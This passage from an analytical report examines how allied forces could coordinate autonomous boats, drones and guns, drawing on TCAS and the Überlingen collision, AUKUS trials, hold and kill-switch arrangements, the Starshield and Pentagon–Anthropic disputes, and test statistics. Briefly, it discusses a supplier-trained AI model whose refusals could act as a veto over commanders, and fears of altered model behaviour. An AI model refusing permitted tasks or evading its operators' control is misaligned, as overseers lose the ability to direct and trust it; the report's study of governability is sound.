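2. At cruising height, that is about when TCAS tells the pilots to act. It chooses to climb or descend, whichever should leave more vertical distance between the aircraft.
3. It sends the other aircraft a message ruling out the same choice. If the first will pass above, the second must pass below.
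4. If both have chosen the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

If each pilot takes five seconds to react, and one then climbs while the other descends at the usual 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft moves about 230 metres in the remaining 30 seconds and they pass about 460 metres apart. If both had climbed, they would still be at the same height. The rule about identification numbers is arbitrary, but it works because every maker uses the same one. Fleets of boats that each learned their own passing side in training have no shared rule of this kind.

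TCAS had no equally clear rule for when its instructions conflicted with those of the controller on the ground. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard, most of them children, and a cargo Boeing with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. In Zurich, one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had shut down the main telephone lines and part of his collision warning system.

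The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller couldn't see this advice and repeated his instruction. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS first told the crews to climb or descend, and everyone on board both aircraft died.

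The equipment on both aircraft had worked and had given compatible advice. German accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what crews should do. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japanese airliners had already nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS's, and Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to look into it.

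In November 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless this would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction to manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

Military planners need a similar rule for every behaviour they standardise. If the harbour standard requires a drone to stay up and its operator orders it down, Nations A and C have to know which it will do. The machine's instruction need not always take priority, because a mistaken one can do much more harm in combat than in civil aviation. An airliner's unnecessary climb uses a little extra fuel, whereas the Patriot crew that deferred to its computer in 2003 killed two allied airmen.

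TCAS had other advantages that a harbour lacks. Regulators could require airlines to fit it, every pilot wants to avoid a collision, and aircraft announce their positions openly. Researchers have shown in a laboratory that forged signals can trigger false TCAS advice, a risk that is tolerable in peacetime aviation but that an enemy could obviously exploit in a war. I therefore think TCAS is a fairly good precedent for the boats and drones, which only need to avoid each other, but a much weaker one for the gun, which has to treat some approaching aircraft as enemies.

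### What allies had agreed by late 2026

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have done some of the most visible work through AUKUS, their security partnership. Its Maritime Big Play exercises bring the three countries' uncrewed systems together at sea.

The candidate for a common software baseline began as an American product, the Autonomy Baseline, a suite of US government-owned software with standard interfaces. *US test naval autonomy technologies under AUKUS Pillar II* (Hill, 2024) describes a July 2024 trial in Michigan in which engineers put the software on small uncrewed boats and demonstrated simultaneous command of more than 80% of the boats tested. That is promising for quick integration, though an operation would need another way to handle the remaining boats.

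Three months later, the partners controlled each other's systems across the Pacific. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* records that operators in the United States controlled craft near Jervis Bay in Australia, and that operators there controlled craft off the American coast. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) reports that the exercise supported plans for an AUKUS-wide Common Control System, which would combine the best parts of the three countries' existing control systems. According to the Royal Navy (2025), a trial in Poland in June 2025 tested whether each nation's computers could use data collected by the others' uncrewed systems.

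The common baseline was still an aim at the start of 2026. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) lists three priorities for the year, which are a shared approach to control software, adoption of an "autonomous baseline", and a test environment for simulating operations. In October, the partners tested more than 40 technologies at sea off California, but The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* reports that the US Navy had not identified them or said when it would share results. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*, published after a week of those tests, a Royal Navy captain still speaks of "developing the common control solutions". None of the three governments appears to have announced that all three navies use the baseline.

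In May 2026 the AUKUS partners announced a joint project on sensors and weapons for underwater drones. The UK government expects the first of these to enter service in 2027 and to be usable across all three fleets (*Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*). That requires common fittings and interfaces, which are easier to agree on than how autonomous systems should behave.

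Published accounts of AUKUS mostly concern communications and joint control. Steering an ally's submarine drone from another continent shows that the messages get through and that the ally is willing to hand over control, but not what an Australian drone will do when a British one crosses its path and both have lost communications. The partners may have tested this without disclosing it.

NATO's work involves more countries. Its Joint Capability Group for Maritime Unmanned Systems advises on REPMUS, an annual exercise that Portugal has led since 2019. Twelve countries, including Ukraine, took part in 2025. According to DVIDS's *Navy Command Co-Hosts Information Sessions to Encourage U.S. Participation*, organisers told American companies to bring mature, tested products to the 2026 exercise, because its purpose was to achieve operational goals with allies rather than to try a machine for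 the first time. The exercise should therefore be better at revealing problems in how systems interact than faults within a single system.

A US Air Force standard for uncrewed aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), separates the software that plans and flies a mission from the aircraft, so that the government can buy them from different companies. In early 2026 the Air Force was using it to combine Collins Aerospace software with a General Atomics aircraft, and Shield AI software with an Anduril aircraft. A representative of the drone software company Swarmer, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*, says A-GRA's goals are interoperability, faster fielding and avoiding dependence on one vendor, for both the United States and its allies. But fitting two companies' products into one aircraft is a different problem from getting two aircraft to behave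 compatibly. A-GRA could make the second problem harder if identical aircraft behave differently because they carry different software.

### The price of common software

Common software saves money and removes many mismatches between allied systems. Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's research chief, said in 2024 that working together would let the AUKUS partners cut the costs of buying, maintaining and training for their systems. But sharing software also means that one fault can stop systems in all three navies at once. The drone boats that idled together in May 2025 were all American, but if allies had been running the same software, boats from several countries could have idled with them.

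TCAS shows how long a shared fault can last. By 2000 European specialists had found that the common logic sometimes failed to reverse its advice when one aircraft didn't follow it. This weakness contributed to the disaster at Überlingen, where TCAS could have reversed its advice and told the Boeing to climb. Every manufacturer's equipment had the flaw because it all used the same logic. The revised specification came out in 2008, and European rules gave airlines until December 2015 to update existing aircraft. Allied navies could probably move faster than the world's airlines, but they too would have to agree a correction, test it and install it in every fleet. An enemy might learn of the fault in the meantime.

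Allies can reduce this risk by sharing only what has to be identical everywhere, such as the rule about who gives way, message formats and clocks. Their target-recognition software can differ. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* similarly argues that interoperability between allies favours open architectures over tightly integrated proprietary ones. With open interfaces, Nations A, B and C could each write their own software to a common specification, so one programmer's mistake wouldn't be copied into all three fleets. A mistake in the specification could still affect all three, as TCAS shows.

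### When allies' principles differ

Two allied systems can exchange every message correctly even when one ally's law or policy forbids what the other's system does. Researchers call this the problem of ethical interoperability. If Nation B's drone feeds target data to Nation C's gun, Nation B is taking part in the gun's attacks, so it needs to know whether those attacks meet its own principles as well as Nation C's.

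The problem also arises within one government. The Pentagon's AI principles require systems to be governable. The American intelligence agencies' principles do not mention governability, although their guidance calls for naming people who can stop a system. In a 2020 exercise, intelligence software searched satellite images for targets, and Army artillery received the results in less than 20 seconds. The agencies could regard the software as an analytical tool, but for the Army it was part of a weapon, so somebody had to be able to stop it.

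Allies have managed legal differences before. Australia and the United Kingdom have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. The treaty lets members operate alongside countries that use these weapons, but a member may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. A human officer can apply that rule, but a drone that automatically sends strike requests to the nearest ally needs the same limit in its software.

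In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), an opinion article in Global Security Review, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that each ally publish an "authority profile" stating which attacks its systems may make and when they must ask a person. Oktenli thinks an enemy could otherwise probe a mixed force to learn which nation's machines hold fire. The profiles would certainly help Nation B, which could read in advance that the gun fires without asking at night. But publishing them might give the enemy the same information without any probing. Sharing them confidentially among the allies would keep most of the benefit.

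A profile still wouldn't prove that the system follows it. Performance figures aren't enough to show that the gun is governable, because that also depends on the crew's training, their procedures and the gun's testing history. Nation C is unlikely to share all of that, even with an ally. One proposed compromise is for allies to agree on a set of systems and uses that are very unlikely to breach anyone's principles, then let each owner certify that its own system belongs in that set.

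The set can include lethal systems such as the Aegis air-defence system, which several navies besides the American one use. Its supporters consider it explainable and controllable enough to satisfy all of them. Supporters of self-certification also argue that an ally caught making a false declaration would damage a valuable relationship. That may deter lying, but honest owners can be wrong about their own systems or fail to pass on what they know, as when the US Army failed to warn its own Patriot crews of a fault that testers had found. Self-certification seems adequate for software that forecasts the weather or schedules repairs, but if a gun will fire near allied aircraft, Nation B could reasonably insist on seeing test results that cover its own drones.

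## Deciding who may stop an ally's system

In another scenario from the harbour example, with invented events and figures, an officer in Nation A's boat control room sees on the shared picture that Nation C's gun is tracking one of Nation B's drones. She knows the drone is friendly, and the gun will fire in ten seconds. She has no authority over the gun and no switch to stop it, only a telephone number for Nation C's liaison officer. Her problem is the opposite of the one in northern Iraq in 1994, when the officer aboard the AWACS could have called off the fighters but didn't know they were about to shoot.

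If the three countries have put a coalition commander in charge of the harbour, she might expect him to stop the gun. Whether he can depends on what authority Nation C has delegated to him.

### What governments lend a coalition commander

NATO doctrine distinguishes several degrees of authority. Full command covers everything about a force, including its discipline and supply, and governments keep it over their own troops even inside a coalition. They usually lend the coalition commander operational control, which allows the commander to assign tasks to a unit within limits of mission, time or place. Tactical control covers only the local movements needed for a task. Governments also attach restrictions called caveats, such as a ban on operating outside one region, and a senior national officer can refuse orders that break them.

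Such refusals do happen. In June 1999 NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted troops to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo so that Russian reinforcements couldn't land. The British general there, Mike Jackson, refused, and the British government backed him.

None of these powers gives a commander his own switch for an ally's system. If Nation C gives the harbour commander tactical control of the gun, he may order its crew to cover the eastern entrance or to hold fire. The crew carries out the order with Nation C's controls and can object if it breaks a caveat. A switch on the commander's desk would save time, but it would remove the crew's chance to refuse an order, as Jackson did. Nation C therefore has a serious reason not to install one, even if it trusts the commander.

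### Four ways to hold the gun

The allies could settle the matter in at least four ways:

| Who can hold the gun | Delay after Nation A's officer notices | Risk of misuse | What Nation C gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only Nation C | 25 seconds | None by allies, but the crew may not believe the warning | Nothing |
| The coalition commander | 13 seconds by voice order, 8 with his own switch | He may silence the gun to suit his own government | The last word on when its own gun fires |
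| Any ally, for a short time | 2 seconds | A careless, hacked or disaffected ally can silence the gun during a raid | A brief veto, shared with every ally |
| The gun itself, on a shared signal | Under 1 second, and nobody has to notice | An enemy who captures a drone can use its signal | Its discretion in individual cases |

When only ten seconds remain to stop an ally's system, a telephone call or a commander's voice order will fail, even if the commander has the authority to order the stop. He can stop the system in time only if he has his own switch.

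Nation C can shorten the first delay, of 25 seconds, without giving up any authority. Getting through to the liaison officer takes ten seconds, explaining which aircraft is friendly takes another ten, and the crew take five to act. If a liaison officer from Nation B sat beside the gun crew with a live link to the drones' control room, a warning might take three seconds and the crew's response another three. This is probably the cheapest improvement, but it only works if the crew believe the officer.

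If the coalition commander has the switch, a foreign officer could stop Nation C's crew on the breakwater from shooting at something that is about to hit them. Nation C's government is unlikely to accept that. It could reserve the right, in self-defence, to ignore a hold for any object within 200 metres of the gun. Nation B would then have to keep its drones outside that range.

Letting any ally call a hold resembles a rule armies already use on firing ranges, where anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. A right to stop fire is also easier to share than a right to open it. The hold has to last long enough for someone with more authority to take over. If Nation A's officer presses the button two seconds after noticing a problem and reports to the commander at the same time, the commander's voice order arrives 13 seconds after she noticed, so the hold must last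 11 seconds. If the decision has to come from Nation C by telephone, the hold must last 23 seconds. A real attack drone flying at 40 metres a second would cover 440 metres during the shorter hold and 920 during the longer one. Faster consultation shortens the hold, which makes it much safer to grant.

A shared signal would remove the need for consultation. Each of Nation B's drones could broadcast a coded message, and the gun would hold fire on any aircraft that sent a valid one. Nation C would consent once, when it agreed to the rule, and could not reconsider for a particular drone in the seconds before a shot. The allies could instead reverse the rule, so that the gun fires only while it receives a permission signal, but then anyone who jammed the signal would stop the gun from firing.

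These arrangements can be combined. The signal could protect drones that are transmitting properly, and the short hold could cover a drone whose transmitter has failed. Nation C would keep the power to shut the gun down completely, since only its crew can judge what else the gun is protecting.

### When the supplier can stop it

Like an ally, the company that supplies a weapon's software or communications may be able to stop it, and a government may be able to make the company do so.

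American policy now tries to close this route for American forces. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as a ban on "kill switches", with the loss of the contract as the ultimate penalty. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) likewise predicts that the policy will reach suppliers as contract terms. But the memorandum requires that companies lack the capability to do these things, and a contract can only forbid them to use it. Meeting the requirement also takes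 engineering, such as running the software on government computers and letting only the government install updates.

The memorandum's ban names companies and adversaries, but not allied governments. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), covers any entity, "commercial or otherwise". On that reading, if Nation C were the United States, Nation A's hold button would need American approval in advance. Washington could give that approval in an agreement about the harbour, so the rule doesn't exclude any of the four arrangements, but the button would have to be negotiated before the gun is deployed.

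The memorandum also makes no matching promise to allies who buy American systems, and a recent case in Ukraine shows why they might want one. Ukrainian drones use Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), their links began cutting out on the night of 13 October 2026 whenever a drone flew faster than about 100 miles an hour. A Ukrainian communications specialist quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said the armed forces had received no warning and the limit had disrupted several missions. Full speed returned on 24 October. By mid-November President Zelensky was reporting new restrictions, and later that month Ukrainian military sources said the limit applied only over Russian-occupied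 territory.

The limit hardly affected stationary terminals, but it crippled strike drones and interceptors that needed a link at high speed, without anyone having to switch them off. It is still unclear who was responsible. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, first said that the American government decides such limits. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports that he then wrote that his company had enforced its terms. *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (Indian Express, 2026) explains that he meant the terms of the civilian service, and that he still denied responsibility for the limits on the military one. According to TechRadar, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the slowdown, Reuters pointed to the White House, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision was Musk's, and SpaceX said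 that nothing had changed.

### The F-35 and the missing kill switch

European governments have similarly worried that Washington could remotely disable the F-35, the American fighter that many of them fly. In February 2026 a Dutch radio station asked Gijs Tuinman, the state secretary for defence, whether Europeans could change the jet's software without American consent. He answered that "you can jailbreak an F-35" just like an iPhone, and declined to elaborate. Jailbreaking means bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions on what software a device will run.

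There is no public evidence that the F-35 has a kill switch, and nobody has shown that it can be jailbroken. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* reports that defence officials and analysts have rejected the idea of a remote shut-off. Thubron (2026), in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, quotes a security specialist who points out that independent researchers can't buy the jet, so any weakness in its software is unlikely to become public. Even if a jailbreak succeeded, the owner would probably lose all future upgrades.

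F-35s rely on an American-run network for spare parts, maintenance and software updates, and on mission data files that describe enemy radars and missiles. *Minister obrony mówi wprost*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, puts the number of F-35s in Europe at about 300 and says that most users have no right to modify the software. A jet without fresh mission data could still fly, but its pilot would know less about the threats ahead. If Washington withdrew its support, the fleets would decline gradually, giving their owners some chance to negotiate or adapt, whereas the Starshield limit took effect overnight. Withdrawing F-35 support would therefore be poorly suited to stopping a single mistaken attack, though it could put strong pressure on an ally.

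In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut allies off from some advanced AI by ordering the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers Europe's alarm overblown. He describes the brief shut-off as a hasty reaction to an alleged way round the models' safeguards, and says the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies than making its most profitable companies turn customers away. He also notes that the European Union asked for a guarantee of future access and didn't get one. His argument is reassuring about the government's motives, but a military planner also has to consider what the government is able to do, and the order showed that it could cut off allies' access at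 short notice.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has accused Anthropic of posing the same kind of threat to US forces. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the exclusions. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

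The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. An under secretary also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Hegseth objected more broadly that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that its models couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

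In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The company also cannot see what users ask the model. The Pentagon can change a deployed model only by replacing it with a new one, which it and its cloud providers test first. The two exclusions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim of secret access and was arguing mainly that it couldn't trust the company.

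A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim about models already deployed. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply altered updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" manipulation of Claude's design. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law applies to a company's actions regardless of its motives.

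On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No decision had appeared by early December, so the appeals court's ruling stands for now.

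The two rulings are compatible on the technical point, since neither depends on Anthropic being able to switch off a model in use. Anthropic can still decide in training what a model will refuse to do, which is awkward for governability. A targeting model that refuses to attack when its confidence is low does what the Defense Innovation Board asked for in 2019, but a commander can see the same refusal as a veto if the supplier chose when it occurs. The Pentagon can reduce the problem by testing each model before use, though tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

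### More buttons, more break-ins

Each new way to stop the gun makes it more governable, and gives an enemy or a wavering partner another way to disable it. Suppose several control rooms around the harbour have a hold button. Each has a 30% chance of noticing a mistaken attack in time, and on any night there is a 1% chance that an enemy has broken into it. If the rooms are independent of each other:

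| Control rooms with a button | Chance that at least one stops a mistaken attack | Chance that an enemy controls at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 6 | 88% | 6% |
| 12 | 99% | 11% |

Going from one room to three adds 36 percentage points of protection and two of exposure, while going from six to 12 adds only about ten points of protection and more than five of exposure. The real benefit of extra rooms is probably smaller, because their staff see the same information and will tend to miss the same mistakes. So the allies should give stop buttons to the few rooms whose staff know something the gun's crew don't, starting with Nation B's.

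The power of each button matters as much as the number of buttons. A hold that covers a single aircraft for 11 seconds is much less useful to an enemy than one that stops the whole gun from firing until somebody restores it. An enemy attacking with many drones could still use short holds to protect each drone in turn, so Nation C might limit each control room to two holds in ten minutes. If every room has its own key, Nation C can withdraw one ally's button without affecting the others.

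A wavering partner is harder to guard against than a hacker because its commands are genuine. Nation B might fall out with Nation C over the war and start calling holds during real attacks, each with a plausible excuse. A log that records which control room called each hold would at least make the pattern visible. Ukraine had no such log, and seven weeks after the first Starshield restriction, the people involved were still blaming each other.

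NSPM-11 makes this trade-off stricter for American systems. An adversary might steal any remote hold, and the memorandum says adversaries must have no such capability. Read literally, the memorandum would allow only switches on the weapon itself. A more workable reading is that a hold must be as secure as its possible consequences warrant, the standard Directive 3000.09 already applies to cybersecurity. The overdue revision of the directive would be the natural place to specify which reading applies.

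### Telling allies the rules

Oktenli's proposal that each ally publish an authority profile would help with part of this. According to the article in Global Security Review, a profile would also list the recall mechanisms that can stop a pending action. Oktenli also proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, regardless of which ally operates it, and suggests that allies discuss autonomous attacks in their existing consultations on deterrence, such as those for which the United States and Japan issued guidelines in December 2024. Those talks assume that ministers and commanders have time to confer, but an ally's machine could open fire before they do and leave the United States with an escalation it did not choose.

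For the harbour, Nation C's profile might fit on a page:

- Between sunset and sunrise, the gun may fire at small uncrewed aircraft without asking anyone.
- Nations A and B may each hold its fire on one aircraft for 11 seconds, over a named radio channel.
- The coalition commander may extend a hold, except for objects within 200 metres of the gun.
- Nation C will announce any change at least an hour before it takes effect.

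Writing the page would be well worth the effort if it led Nation B to discover that its control room doesn't monitor the named channel, a fault much like the mismatched radios of 1994, or to keep its drones on the ground at night.

Governments may still resist. Caveats can be politically embarrassing, and in Afghanistan some NATO members did not declare theirs, so commanders might not learn of a restriction until a contingent refused a task. Profiles also go out of date. An American profile written in December 2026 would have to rely on a January 2023 directive whose replacement was due in September 2026. In a crisis, when allies most need to know each other's rules, a government might also loosen its own without telling them.

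A confidential profile with an expiry date, written for each operation, would be less embarrassing and less likely to be out of date. The common halt procedure is the more valuable half of the proposal, but it is harder to agree on because each ally must give others some power over its weapons. Without it, Nation A's officer would know exactly which rule the gun was following but could only telephone to ask for it to be stopped.

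## Testing systems together and watching them in service

Nation C could fire its gun at a thousand target drones before sending it to the harbour and still not foresee the accident, because none of the targets would be inspecting a boat. Nation B could fly its drones for a year over boats that hold a steady course. The fault appears only when a boat, a drone and a gun meet, so somebody has to test them together. (The harbour figures in this section are invented.)

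*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) pointed out that each part of a multi-agent system tends to have its own test strategy, and that it was unclear how to combine these strategies. Guidance from the US Department of Defense has since improved. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the rest of its system and its crew, and to look for emergent behaviour. However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore excludes boats that learned in a simulator to pass only boats of the same type, even though these most need testing with other types.

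### Counting the trials

Suppose 12 types of system share the harbour. They make 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. If three software versions of each type are in use, each pair can meet in nine ways, which makes 594 pairings. (Two boats of the same type can also meet, which would add another 72.)

The allies want to show that a failure, such as a collision or a mistaken shot, occurs in under 1% of encounters. If a pairing's true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

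n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

A pairing that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Statisticians' "rule of three" generalizes this to n trials without a failure, after which the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is very close to −3.

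The 594 pairings need 300 trials each, or 178,200 in all. A test range that ran 50 trials a day would take almost ten years. Testing groups of three would take nearly 1.8 million trials, because 12 types make 220 such groups and each group can meet in 27 combinations of versions.

Even if all 594 pairings passed 300 trials each without a failure, those 178,200 trials would show only that each pairing probably fails less than about 1% of the time. A drone and a gun that meet 20 times a night and fail 1% of the time would have an accident about every five nights. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials per pairing. If all 594 pairings failed exactly 1% of the time, about 29 would still pass 300 trials by luck. Even a good pairing, with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. Engineers must then either run about 175 more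 trials without another failure or change the software and start again.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why they may not be. One failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely, or a machine can linger in conditions that it handles badly. Suppose Nation C runs its 300 trials on ten nights, 30 a night, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.2. By a standard correction, they are worth only about

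300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

independent trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 7%. Nation C would learn more from ten trials on each of 30 nights.

Salako and Zhao also show that a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few failures. A perfect record may mean that the system is reliable, or that its failures come in clusters that the tests happened to miss. A few isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

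Carmakers have a similar problem. By the rule of three, they would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compared several statistical methods and found the required mileage "prohibitively high" with all of them.

### Cutting the work

The largest saving comes from limiting the number of software versions. Hazard analysis can then show which pairs are dangerous enough to need the full 300 trials:

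| What the allies allow or test | Pairings | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three versions of each type | 594 | 178,200 |
| Two versions of each type | 264 | 79,200 |
| One version of each type | 66 | 19,800 |
| One version, and only the 12 most dangerous pairs | 12 | 3,600 |

The last option is practical. It would take only 3,900 trials, including 300 of the boat, drone and gun together. But a country that installed an update late would have to keep its machines out of the harbour, and the allies would be relying on their analysts to have identified every dangerous pair.

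Earlier evidence can replace some trials too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state how confident they are before testing, and the calculation makes the least favourable assumption about everything they leave unstated. Suppose simulations have made Nation C's engineers 80% sure that a pairing fails at most once in 1,000 encounters. The least favourable assumption is that it otherwise fails just over 1% of the time, since that is the unacceptable rate hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n trials without a failure, the odds in the pairing's favour are

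4 × (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

They reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 173 trials. Engineers who start 90% sure need 83, but those who start 50% sure need 326, which is more than the simple rule requires. The saving therefore depends on the quality of the simulations behind the initial confidence.

Testers also have to vary the conditions. Four conditions with three settings each make 81 combinations, but nine trials are enough to include every pair of settings at least once:

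| Trial | Weather | Radio link | Boat | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clear | Good | Steady | Circling |
| 2 | Clear | Weak | Turning | Diving |
| 3 | Clear | Jammed | Stopped | Returning |
| 4 | Rain | Good | Turning | Returning |
| 5 | Rain | Weak | Stopped | Circling |
| 6 | Rain | Jammed | Steady | Diving |
| 7 | Fog | Good | Stopped | Diving |
| 8 | Fog | Weak | Steady | Returning |
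| 9 | Fog | Jammed | Turning | Circling |

This design is called a covering array. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, explains why such a small set can work. In studies between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers found that one or two factors triggered most software failures, and that all or nearly all involved six or fewer.

Testing every pair of settings is not enough. None of the nine trials has a drone diving over a turning boat while the link is jammed, which is when the gun is likely to make its mistake. Covering every group of three settings takes 27 trials. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may always depend on one more factor than the tests covered, so testers usually add other methods such as random testing. NIST's evidence also comes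 mainly from conventional software, and a neural network may react to image details that nobody would list as a factor.

A covering array doesn't measure how often a failure occurs either. A gun that misfires once in 50 foggy encounters would probably pass all 27 trials. Nation C can get both kinds of evidence by running the 27-trial design 11 times, which comes to 297 trials, almost the number it needed anyway.

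The same mathematics applies to software versions. If all 12 types can operate at once, fewer than 20 well-chosen mixes of versions will cover all 594 pairings. Running each mix 300 times would test every pairing at least 300 times in under 6,000 sessions, provided every pair in the mix meets in every session. But when something goes wrong among 12 machines, it is much harder to work out which ones caused it.

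Simulators can run far more encounters than a test range, and they let testers search for failures by adjusting speeds and distances. CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may not correspond to performance in operations, so developers should agree early with testers and operators on what to measure. Allies can save work by sharing a simulator, but an error in it can then affect all their tests. If it models radar as working perfectly over rough water, all three countries' systems may pass in the simulator and fail in the harbour. Some live trials should therefore repeat simulated ones, to check that the simulator correctly predicts how close the machines come to each other.

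American policy has been slow to adopt such tools. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, Congress's auditors found that policies for most major weapon programmes largely leave out both repeated testing during development and the use of digital twins, simulations that engineers update with data from the real machine. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the auditors' 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

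### Causing faults on purpose

A stop function may get little use in normal service. If the gun develops one fault per 1,000 hours, Nation C would need about 34 years of continuous operation to see its cut-off handle 300 of them. Testers can instead cause the faults themselves, a method called fault injection. For the harbour, they might try:

| Injected fault | Correct response | What a test of one system would miss |
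| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut a boat's link as a drone passes over it | The boat slows, leaves the channel and stops | The drone treats the stopped boat as suspicious and dives |
| Repeat a drone's old position reports with their original times | The gun ignores them and follows the rule for a drone that doesn't answer | The gun protects a patch of empty sky instead of the drone |
| Crash the gun's main software in the middle of an attack | A separate cut-off locks the trigger | The shared picture still shows the gun as working |
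| Send Nation A's hold command with an expired key | The gun rejects it and alerts Nation A | Nation A's officer believes the hold worked |
| Jam every link at once | Every system enters its safe state | The drones fly home through the gun's field of fire |

Testers should record the slowest responses as well as the average. Suppose the gun takes three seconds to shoot down a target. A cut-off that works in 1.5 seconds on average looks safe, but if it takes four seconds in one trial out of 20, it comes too late in that trial.

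The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing and failure path testing among its methods. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often untestable or poorly defined. The requirement "The gun shall stop promptly" is untestable because no result would clearly violate it, but testers can measure whether the gun stops within two seconds in 99% of trials.

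Testers can only inject faults that somebody has thought of, and these are often simpler than real ones. Unplugging a cable cuts a link completely, for example, while a corroded connector may lose one message in five for a week. Faults can also occur together. Ten kinds of fault make 45 pairs, and a covering array can reduce the number of tests needed here too.

### Testing without revealing secrets

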